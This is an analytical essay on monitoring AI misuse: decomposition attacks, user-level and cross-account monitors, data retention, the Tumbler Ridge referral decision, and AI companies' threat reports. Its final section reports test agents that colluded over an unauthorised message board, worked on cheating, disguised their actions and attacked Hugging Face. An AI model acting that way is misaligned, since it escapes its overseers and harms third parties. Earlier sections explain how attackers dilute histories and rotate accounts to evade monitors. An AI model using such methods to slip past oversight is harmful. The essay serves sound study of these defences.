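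Uplift also depends on the weak model, so it can fall as freely available models improve, even if the guarded model's safeguards don't change. The researchers found similar uplift with other open models, but all the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

Fifty questions are a small sample. If they represent a larger set of similar questions, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's true rate is about 37% to 64%. Choosing among listed answers is also easier than working out a procedure. And because the rate is measured on single questions, it is weak evidence about performance on a project that needs many correct answers.

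### What a user's history adds to detection

The study reports detection as AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of harmful cases a detector catches against its false positive rate as its threshold changes. AUC equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

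Llama Guard 3, classifying one request at a time, had an AUC of 0.60 on split requests and 0.71 on jailbreaks. After Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained it on examples of the same attacks, its AUC rose to 0.76 on split requests and 0.89 on jailbreaks, so split requests were still harder to detect.

For the user-level test, the trained Llama Guard scored every request in a user's history and kept up to 30 of the most suspicious. A model then classified the user based on those requests together. This raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with Llama Guard as the final classifier, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model. The larger model was probably better at detecting what several requests had in common.

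The gain for Llama Guard is surprisingly small. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.76 means that harmful requests score about one standard deviation higher on average. If a user sent ten harmful requests with independent errors, averaging their scores would raise AUC to about 0.99. But if only ten of the user's 100 requests were harmful, averaging all 100 would leave AUC at 0.76.

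An attacker can cause such dilution deliberately by sending many harmless requests. A monitor that reads only a user's latest requests is especially easy to evade, because newer requests soon replace the harmful ones. Selecting the most suspicious requests from the whole history avoids that problem, but dilution still raised false positive rates significantly for every classifier in the study. Long histories also make innocent users look more suspicious, since the 30 most suspicious of 400 harmless requests will usually look worse than 30 picked at random.

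Each simulated user had between 10 and 400 requests, drawn from split versions of the refused questions and of WMDP questions that models willingly answer. The harmless users therefore asked about sensitive subjects far more than most people do, which makes them unusually hard to tell apart from attackers. But a randomly assembled history lacks the false starts and changes of plan of a real project, so the results could be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

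A detector with a high AUC can also have very low precision, because AUC doesn't depend on how rare harmful users are. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUC of 0.86 catches about 21% of harmful users at a false positive rate of 1%. If a service has a million users and 100 are harmful, the detector would catch about 21 of them and flag about 10,000 innocent people.

### Attackers with several accounts

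User-level monitoring relies on a company being able to link all of a person's requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can rotate between accounts, although each new account takes some effort and may look suspicious. Some of the same researchers later built a monitor that works across accounts. The monitor, described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), groups similar requests from different users and has a language model judge a group once enough suspicious signs accumulate.

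They tested it on simulated cyberattacks, each divided among separate AI agents and hidden in traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, their monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns and a standard monitor caught 55%. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 81% to 87% and the standard one caught 75%, at false positive rates between 2% and 3%. The researchers report that their monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, and a real service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

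These recall rates are measured per campaign, while the false positive rates are measured per harmless conversation. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor blocks any of its harmful requests, even a late one. At a false positive rate of 1.47% per conversation, a harmless user with ten conversations would have about a 14% chance of at least one refusal, if errors were independent. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, the monitor would interrupt about 400 harmless conversations, more than the total number of harmful ones.

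The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt under different user names. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, whereas within a single conversation the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off. A repeated attack may therefore be easier to spot across accounts than within one long chat.

Another proposal is to search past requests before judging a new one. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, trained a small search model to find requests that serve the same goal even when their topics differ. A second model then judges the new request alongside the ones found. One such judge recognised 52% of requests that belonged to harmful tasks when it could read one earlier request, and 74% when it could read five. Its precision stayed at about 91%, though the test had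 a far higher share of harmful tasks than ordinary traffic does.

The search also has to find the right requests. When Liao and colleagues hid the test requests among 50,000 from real users, the top result came from the same task 95.7% of the time. Adding similar-looking requests from other tasks lowered this to 77.2%. In the hardest version of the test, the five search models ranked a matching request first for 88% to 96% of harmless tasks but only 51% to 62% of harmful ones. A wrong match can make an innocent request look like part of a plot, and an attacker who uses several accounts may still escape the search. The researchers therefore offer their method as a way to choose cases for review, not as a complete defence.

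### An account is not an actor

All of these monitors infer from visible signs that certain requests belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when those signs are missing in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. Three accounts might each ask for one harmless part of a harmful program. They may belong to three strangers, or to one person who combines the answers on their own computer. If the text, timing and account details are the same in both cases, the service's logs are identical, and a monitor can't tell the cases apart from them, even with unlimited computing power or a better language model.

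Suppose a company is willing to block 1% of harmless requests for some piece of information. If an attacker's request looks exactly like the harmless ones, the monitor also blocks it only 1% of the time. An attacker who makes independent attempts from unconnected accounts has a 99% chance of getting the information on the first attempt and a 99.99% chance within two. Even if the company blocked half of these requests, an attacker would succeed within ten attempts 99.9% of the time. The company can't use the blocked requests to improve the monitor either, because it can't tell from the log whether they came from attackers or ordinary users.

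Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested this with 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. They allowed monitors to block at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. No monitor reliably stopped the attacks while staying within both limits. One monitor came from *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), published four months earlier with the same lead author. It uses no account data. In its original test it caught more than 76% of harmful tasks with a false positive rate below 0.2%, but it blocked nothing at the setting chosen to meet the new limits.

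The contrast arises largely because the later study compared attacks with harmless requests for exactly the same thing. That is a hard test, and real attackers may be less careful. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' cross-account monitor worked partly because attackers left traces, and Anthropic has uncovered a real espionage campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions. Stateful monitoring can therefore still catch many attackers, but a good detection rate against careless attackers is weak evidence that it would catch someone who avoids leaving traces.

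The theoretical limit also has exceptions. If honest users ask for sensitive information through stable accounts that the company recognises, the company can be more suspicious of newcomers. That works well against an attacker who tries only once, but retries remove most of the benefit. Sun, Zhao and colleagues conclude that a lasting defence needs either evidence from outside the log, such as a reliable link between accounts, or a constraint, such as a real cost for creating new identities or limits on what people can do with the answers.

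### Keeping the data

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and replies for its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, because a company can't compare requests it has deleted. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that "Some attacks only become visible across multiple requests". The rule mainly affected businesses with "zero data retention", meaning that Anthropic didn't keep their conversations. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can do so in certain cases, such as after an automatic flag. The system logs each access.

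Many companies in regulated industries found the 30-day retention rule hard to accept. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, it led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models. Anthropic then offered eligible customers an alternative, which it describes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage, and Anthropic's software scans them for patterns and sends alerts to the customer's staff. Eligible customers could use the models without retention until the new system was ready, but the 30-day rule still applies to others.

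According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, the company faced the same problem because its safety systems for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system that looks for patterns across interactions without letting employees see the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal. When investigating severe risks, OpenAI still reserves the right to end zero retention for a particular customer and to have people review flagged content.

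Both designs limit what the AI companies' employees can see, but software still has to read a record of what people wrote over time. Sending alerts to the customer should work well when someone has stolen an employee's password, but less well if the customer's own managers are misusing the model.

### Identifying people, and suspecting the wrong ones

Linking activity to individual users more reliably can protect innocent users as well as expose guilty ones. OpenAI recommends that developers who build products on its models attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled code that stays the same for each end user without revealing their name. If OpenAI detects enough suspicious cybersecurity activity from an organisation that doesn't use these codes, it may temporarily cut off the whole organisation. If the organisation does use them, OpenAI can suspend just the user concerned.

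The code links only requests made under the identity the developer assigned, so it can't show that two accounts in different apps belong to the same person, and a blocked user can return under a new name. OpenAI therefore tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, which may require stricter identity checks. In April 2025, an analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025) noted that OpenAI's own ID check verified organisations, not individual users. Checking everyone's identity would make decomposition harder, but it would also deter people with good reasons for anonymity, such as someone asking about an abusive partner. Mistaken blocks can also be hard to undo, since OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual identifier, according to its guidance on biological and chemical misuse.

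Researchers and students face a particular risk of being wrongly flagged because their ordinary work involves sensitive subjects. A microbiology student may send hundreds of requests in a term, including 30 about how pathogens spread. A monitor that keeps only the most suspicious requests would save those 30 and discard the essay plans and exam questions that explain them. The full history might clear the student, but storing and reading it would intrude further on their privacy.

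OpenAI already bases some safety checks on an account's history. If an account sends many biology or cybersecurity requests that look risky, the company may temporarily run extra checks on all of that account's requests, even those about other subjects. OpenAI says that a notice about these checks doesn't mean the user has broken a rule. Security professionals and researchers at approved organisations can apply for trusted access, which reduces the interruptions, but a student working alone may not qualify.

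A delay is a reasonable response to such weak evidence, as long as it ends when the suspicious pattern does. A permanent ban is much harder to justify on a score alone. In the example of a million users, a company that banned everyone its detector flagged would ban nearly 500 innocent people for each attacker it caught.

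## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: an account and the person behind it

A company that suspects a user can close the account and also tell the police. OpenAI considered telling the police in June 2025, after it found violent content in a ChatGPT account, but decided against it. On 10 February 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people, six of them children, in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed herself.

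### From flagged messages to a person

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the account. Human reviewers then examined whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) reported that the company's threshold for referral at the time was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

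Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the conversations described gun violence and that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities. British Columbia, which is now suing OpenAI, alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to do so, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

| Step | Unit | Result |
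|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Messages in one account | Human review |
| Human review | Account | Violation of the rules |
| Enforcement | Account | Ban |
| Referral decision | Person, seen only through the account | No report to the police |
| Search after the attack | Person, by name | Discovery of a second account |

Sources describe the first step differently. O'Leary writes that the system detected the account, while Owen and Hayes (2026) write in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a McGill University memo, that the system flagged conversations several times. Both accounts can be true, since a flagged message leads reviewers to the user account that sent it.

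The referral decision is harder than the others because reviewers have to judge what a person will do. They can tell from an account's messages whether it broke a rule. To tell whether its owner is about to attack someone, they also need to know about the person's access to weapons, state of mind and what they tell others, and little of that may appear in a chat. Police had visited this user's home several times about her mental health, most recently in spring 2025. OpenAI's reviewers presumably didn't know about the visits, and the police didn't know about the chats.

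The reviewers may have been right that no attack was imminent, since the shooting came more than seven months later. US prosecutors allege that she discussed preparations with a man in Washington state on Discord, a messaging service, from November 2025. Reviewers can correctly judge in June that no attack is imminent and still miss a person who becomes dangerous by winter, unless someone repeats the assessment.

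### What the ban did

After OpenAI banned the attacker's account, she opened another. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but O'Leary writes that the company discovered the second account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she had continued to use ChatGPT. A tally of banned accounts would count the June ban as a success, even though she had returned to the service.

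A ban can also leave a company knowing less about someone it has reason to worry about. If the ban works, the company no longer sees what the person writes. If the person returns and the company can't link the new account to the old one, reviewers will judge it without the history that led to the ban.

OpenAI's defence in court relies partly on counts of replies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, according to the company, ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. But the refusal count doesn't show what share of her requests ChatGPT refused, and a few harmful answers could matter more than all the refusals. A single refusal is unremarkable, but a record kept for each person might have shown all 1,800 together,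 which would be a strong reason for a closer look even if she had split them between two accounts.

OpenAI also says that she complained about a new version of ChatGPT in autumn 2025 and said she would switch to another AI tool. 凤凰网 reports that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. Since OpenAI had closed her first account in June, this must describe later use. The drop suggests that the new version frustrated her, but if she did move to a competitor, it is little evidence that she had become less dangerous.

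### How OpenAI changed its rules

By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. Reviewers can now refer someone who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria "if it were discovered today".

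She dates the consultation with experts to "several months" before the letter, which suggests that some of this work preceded the shooting. The letter promises better detection of returning users, periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds, and a direct point of contact with Canadian police. It doesn't mention a review of old bans, and new criteria don't affect a closed case unless someone reopens it.

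OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes a process that comes closer to judging the person. Reviewers consider the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. They can ban a user's other accounts and send the most serious cases for more detailed investigation. The rule for telling the police still requires an "imminent and credible risk", so its effect depends on how loosely reviewers read "imminent". Outsiders could judge that better if OpenAI published how many people it refers and how many of those referrals the police consider justified.

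The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

### Legislation and lawsuits

Canada's justice minister threatened to legislate if AI companies didn't improve their safety protocols, according to The Logic. In June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, which would impose a duty on chatbot companies to act responsibly. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that the bill includes crisis intervention protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence. The bill will take time to have any effect because, as the law firm Torys (2026) notes, the government must first set up a new commission, which must then publish each draft regulation for comment. British Columbia's attorney general said the bill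 fell short of what the province wanted, and in September she also asked for a change to the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

Canadian privacy law already permits, but does not require, companies to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. *Danger Was Flagged, but Not Reported* argues that this exception suits clear crises better than the uncertain signs of danger in chatbot conversations.

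A legal requirement might not have changed the decision in June 2025. Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told CKOM that a statutory standard would probably not "differ very much" from the policy OpenAI says it had. If Parliament wrote "imminent and credible" into law, a company could comply and still reach the same conclusion about the same account.

By September, victims and their families had brought 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman in the United States, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. It makes a similar argument in a case about a 2025 shooting in Florida, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT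 Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

A therapist usually knows who the patient is and can ask questions over many sessions, while OpenAI's reviewers see text from an account and may not know who wrote it. This difference supports the company's argument. But its referral criteria now go further than the duty it rejects, because they don't require an identifiable target. OpenAI can make these referrals voluntarily without contradicting its position that the law doesn't require them, but making them weakens any claim that they are impractical.

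On 3 December the judge refused to keep the conversations entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions. OpenAI had cited a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, but she found that the company had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT.

### Screening 100 million people

The main difficulty with referring more people is that mass killers are extremely rare. Suppose a company screens 100 million people for an intention to commit a mass killing, and one in a million, or 100 people, has it. These rates and those that follow are invented. The screening system has a specificity of 99.9%, meaning it clears 99.9% of harmless people.

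The system wrongly flags 0.1% of 99,999,900 harmless people, or about 100,000. Even if it catches all 100 real cases, only about one flagged person in 1,000 is dangerous. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At that scale, the same rates would produce about 900,000 false alarms.

If the company screened the same 100 million people every week, it would wrongly flag between 100,000 and about five million of them in a year, depending on how often it wrongly flagged the same people again.

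Human review would greatly reduce the number of people referred to the police from the 100,000 flagged by the software. If reviewers dismissed 99% of the harmless people and kept 80 of the 100 real cases, they would refer about 1,080 people, of whom 7.4% would be dangerous. This estimate may be optimistic, because violent fiction that the software wrongly flags could also mislead a reviewer.

Now suppose the company lowers its threshold, so that reviewers refer 95 of the real cases and 5% of the harmless people, or about 5,095 people in total. The change adds 15 real cases and 4,000 harmless people, or about 267 harmless people for each additional real case. This ratio is a better measure of the change than the overall share of correct referrals, which includes people the company would have referred anyway.

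### Where to set the threshold

The strongest reason for a lower threshold is that a death can't be undone, while most mistaken referrals do limited harm. A company may also know too little to make the final judgment. Police can compare a referral with earlier calls, firearms records and reports from other services, which may make a weak sign in a chat much stronger. But a referral prevents an attack only if the police can and do act on it, and the screening example doesn't account for this.

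Mistaken referrals can also do harm. OpenAI has argued that reporting users too often could distress young people when officers arrive unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, a law firm that represents families suing the company. The argument suits OpenAI's interests but may still be right, since a police visit to someone in a mental health crisis can go badly. People who fear being reported may also stop mentioning violent thoughts to a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

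Privacy advocates object to both the monitoring and the referrals. JCCF (2026), a Canadian civil liberties group, warns that responses to the shooting may violate the right against unreasonable search. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to monitor users more and disclose more conversations to police. That seems likely if regulators penalise missed cases but ignore false alarms.

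Laidlaw wants a narrowly drafted law under which companies tell the police about serious concerns, but she says in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".

Hindsight makes the Tumbler Ridge decision look easier than it was. The public learned of this account because its owner killed people, and doesn't hear about similar accounts whose owners hurt nobody. Judging the old threshold fairly would require knowing how many such accounts OpenAI reviewed in 2025, since reporting all of them might have led to anywhere from ten police visits to ten thousand.

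The imminence requirement still looks harder to defend than the credibility requirement. Dropping credibility would bring in many novelists, gamers and angry teenagers, whereas relaxing imminence would mainly add people whose threats reviewers already find believable but who haven't set a date. For cases that still fall short, a company could schedule another review, ask a threat assessment specialist, or watch more closely for the user's return. If it only bans the account, it acts on its suspicion without finding out whether the person is dangerous.

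## Threat reports from OpenAI and Anthropic: campaigns

The Tumbler Ridge attacker had two ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI didn't connect them in time. A campaign can involve hundreds of accounts on several services, run by people who hide how the accounts are connected. OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports about campaigns they have found and shut down. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes looking for patterns in what attackers do "rather than isolated model interactions".

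### How investigators connect accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an influence operation with about 70 fake news websites. Each site looked like an independent local newsroom, with invented journalists and its own account on X. More than 250 other fake X accounts commented on the articles.

The operators registered the websites' domains from France within a ten-week period in mid-2025, and all the sites ran on the same hosting setup. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) within three minutes of each other. Anthropic linked the sites to one Claude account, which it traced to a French advertising agency.

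Together, these signs are very hard to explain as coincidence. Any one of them would not prove much, because unrelated websites often share a host, and real newspapers print the same agency story within minutes of each other.

Who paid is less clear. The sites supported different political sides in different countries, which suggests a business that sells influence. Anthropic couldn't confirm any customers, but it saw signs that at least one had a stake in the DRC–Rwanda conflict. The DRC page was the network's most shared at the time, and most of the fake accounts following the network in its first weeks had ties to the DRC. This is better evidence than the heavy focus on the DRC that Anthropic describes, because the 318 articles about that country were less than 4% of the at least 8,913 that the network published.

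The number of accounts is a poor guide to the size of a campaign. In another of Anthropic's cases, one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. Counting banned accounts would make that operation look 29 times as large as the one with 70 websites.

Investigators also have to decide where one campaign ends and another begins. OpenAI found an X account that had posted both a cartoon made with ChatGPT and images that fake accounts from an earlier operation had shared. It called this overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection", so the two remain separate operations in its reports. Anthropic, by contrast, treated a group of accounts linked to an Iranian opposition movement as one operation, although they had no account infrastructure in common and showed no visible coordination. It grouped them because they used a shared AI agent whose memory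 files contained the same instructions for everyone. Such files let people take part in a campaign without contacting each other.

### What ChatGPT's operators wrote in "Dark Clark"

In October 2026 OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts from Russia that belonged to an operation it calls "Dark Clark". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), much of the activity seemed designed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Some of it aimed to influence politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators appear to have controlled a self-described research platform, the Social Research Center, through a fake persona called Mia Clark. The available evidence suggests that the centre's employees in Latin America didn't know they were working for a Russian group.

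The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports on their work for an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to write campaign content. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also covers internal reporting in a separate Iranian operation, which placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines.

A message classifier would probably have found very little. A progress report in office prose contains no threats or slurs, and none of the 13 categories in OpenAI's moderation endpoint covers political deception. A classifier told to look for covert influence might have done better, because a report about running a fake persona is more incriminating than an article criticising Ukraine, which any columnist could have written. The Bangladeshi operator was similarly frank, writing in internal messages that "no one knows the news is fake".

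A single message can therefore expose a campaign without causing any of its harm. But the number of such messages mostly depends on how much paperwork the operators did with ChatGPT. If they had written their reports in a word processor, there would have been no such messages, and the campaign would still have continued.

Judging each person separately would have had a different problem. An employee who used a chatbot to polish an article for the centre may not have meant to deceive anyone, and a reviewer would then be right to clear them, even though the article was part of the campaign.

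Anthropic describes a fraud that a judge could have missed even after reading every conversation. Claude played invented personas on a network of dating apps and handled about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Users saw roughly three personas for every real person and had to pay to keep chatting once they reached a limit. The operator's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no exchange showed the deception or the payments. To recognise the fraud, a judge needed to know that the app presented the personas as real people. In a few sampled exchanges, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, which was another warning sign. Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

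### How far a campaign spreads

Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-category scale that the Brookings Institution published in 2020. Category One operations stay within one community on one platform. Category Two operations use several platforms but reach no real audience outside their own network, and Category Three operations spread to several communities on several platforms. An operation reaches Category Four when mainstream media carry its material and Category Five when celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it. Category Six is for operations that provoke a policy response or another concrete action, or that call for violence.

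| Operation | Main output that the AI company reported | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | One |
| 70 fake news websites | At least 8,913 articles | Two |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | At least 300 stories and 1,500 headlines | Three |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Daily scripts and posts | Four |
| Dark Clark | Internal reports | Five |

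OpenAI rated Dark Clark, and Anthropic rated the other four. The highest-rated operation is the one in which the company saw the least campaign content, so ranking these campaigns by their number of harmful messages would have been very inaccurate.

Dark Clark is the first Category Five operation that OpenAI has disrupted. Bot Mutiny, citing NPR, notes that the operators said news outlets had picked up their false stories. News coverage alone would justify only Category Four, so the higher rating requires evidence that prominent people also spread the material. The operators' own reports would be weak evidence of that, because people reporting results to a superior have a reason to exaggerate. Public posts or speeches that repeat the operation's claims would be much better evidence.

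The lower categories also leave room for judgement. Anthropic placed the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but it found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. A Malaysian operation with about a thousand fake accounts was placed in Category Two because it had spread across platforms without reaching real communities. On the published evidence, the Bangladeshi operation arguably belonged in Category Two as well.

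A campaign's category on the scale effectively depends on its most successful moment. If a senator repeats one false story, the campaign can reach Category Five even if nobody read its other thousand posts. That makes sense for influence operations, since one such moment may matter more than everything else they publish. But the category doesn't show how many people believed the story or changed their vote.

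### One hacker and 42 targets

For cyberattacks, Anthropic tries to assess uplift, meaning how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it. It considers the speed, scale and depth of the operation.

One of Anthropic's cases concerns a single French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers in spring 2026. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacker had broken into at least 14. From one platform for managing political campaigns, the hacker took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacker combined these with tens of millions of rows of data from other breaches to build a search engine that let anyone search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

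The evidence of speed includes an attack tool that the hacker developed and tested with Claude in one session. The evidence of scale is the 42 targets, and the evidence of depth is a complete search platform built by one person. Anthropic says that campaigns like this would have needed many skilled people even a year earlier.

That may well be true, but nobody observed the same hacker working without AI, so Anthropic had to rely on its investigators' judgement rather than a baseline like those in the covert misuse benchmarks. The fairest comparison may be with the same hacker using another company's model or a freely available one, rather than no AI. Claude's uplift would probably be smaller on that comparison, although the harm to the 14 organisations would be the same.

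AI can also increase a campaign's output without a matching increase in harm. The 70 fake news sites published in about 20 languages, which would once have required a large staff, but most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little visible engagement. Anthropic warns against treating the AI's autonomy as a measure of a cyberattack's severity. A human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it describes.

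The hacker's campaign counts as one operation, 14 breached organisations or at least 140,000 stolen records, depending on the unit. The account is a particularly poor unit here because the hacker worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use Claude. The activity therefore appeared under legitimate customers' names. A company that judged only accounts might have blamed those customers and lost track of the hacker, who could switch to another key.

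Anthropic estimates that the hacker took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases, and the count of "at least 14" break-ins may be incomplete.

### What 67% of 832 accounts means

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (June 2026) examines a much larger sample of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques.

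In *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya highlighted that 67.3% of the 832 accounts, or about 560, used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. That percentage applies to the 832 accounts, not to all Claude users. If Claude had ten million users, 560 people would be about one in 18,000.

The figure covers only 832 of the accounts banned for cyber misuse. Anthropic selected these because it had enough detail to map their techniques. People who write malware with Claude probably leave longer and clearer records than people banned after a few suspicious questions, so malware writers may be overrepresented among the 832.

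Suppose Anthropic had banned 5,000 accounts for malicious cyber activity. The share of all banned accounts that had made offensive tools would be 28% if 20% of those outside the study had made them, and 86% if 90% had. The study's findings are consistent with either figure.

The share of attacks is even harder to infer from the study, because it counts accounts. An account that helps attack 50 companies counts once, and so does one that produces malware that never works. The study also leaves out attackers who use other models or no AI, since Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models. It can show that attacks by the selected accounts are becoming more autonomous, but that isn't enough to support Mishcon de Reya's conclusion that cyberattacks in general are.

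The 67.3% is still useful to Anthropic's investigators because it shows which kind of activity was most common in the cases they could describe well, and it may help them decide where to look next. To estimate how common that activity is among users, they would need a random sample of ordinary accounts.

### Cases without a denominator

Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel cases it has found, which "aren't typical misuse". Both companies choose which investigations to publish, and neither can include campaigns it failed to detect. Anthropic's first threat report covered one influence operation, and the latest covers nine. That increase could come from more operations, better detection or a decision to publish more of them.

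Detection also depends on outside help. Anthropic found the Central African operation after a tip from investigators who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and the Kenyan one after OpenAI shared a tip about a returning offender on OpenAI's service. Since the Kenyan operator used both companies' services, adding up their reports could count some operators twice.

The reports don't establish why most of the operations they describe reach few people. Anthropic often sees a campaign while its operators are still preparing it, and it bans some operators before they can build an audience. Low engagement may mean that influence operations seldom work, that early bans succeed, or that the more successful operators are better at avoiding detection.

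Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. Anthropic publishes some of the fake websites and social media accounts it found, so other researchers can look for the same hosting, timing and text. They usually can't see the conversations or account data that led the company to link a campaign to a particular organisation or government. In one surveillance case, Anthropic had only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security, and news stories can easily omit such qualifications. The company also has a commercial interest in some of its accusations, because the same report accuses several Chinese AI competitors of secretly copying Claude's abilities.

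OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a cluster of Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The offence, as with the YouTube channels that Google removed, is hiding who is behind the activity, so if the attribution is wrong, there may be no campaign to count.

### When the group consists of AI agents

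A coordinated group can be made up of AI agents as well as people. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate closed environments communicated without permission and worked for several days on ways to cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

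A run is one agent's work on a task from start to finish. Since the agents worked in separate environments, counting agents and counting runs would probably give similar results here. The group consisted of the 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board, and about 58% of them joined the attack. This percentage excludes tested agents that did not use the board. If the unit is the group, the count is one attack by one group.

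The 58% is also a poor estimate of what an agent would do alone. The agents exchanged ideas, so their decisions weren't independent, and statistically the incident is closer to one event than to 700. A safety test that ran each agent in isolation might have found few attacks or none. Researchers would need to observe many separate groups, rather than add more agents to one, to estimate how often groups of agents behave like this.

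Some behaviour makes sense only when the group is considered as a whole. Croxton (2026) writes in *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* that agents disguised their actions and even sacrificed themselves. A reviewer who saw only a sacrificed agent's run might record a failed task and miss how it helped the others. But a single label for the whole group would be unfair to at least one agent, which recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part.

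Jackson and Ford report that in late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board. This gave OpenAI an early chance to look beyond a single agent, because a message board is of little use unless others read it, even if one agent's odd behaviour may not seem alarming. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it could have compared their logs, which is much easier than tracking human attackers across stolen keys and false identities.

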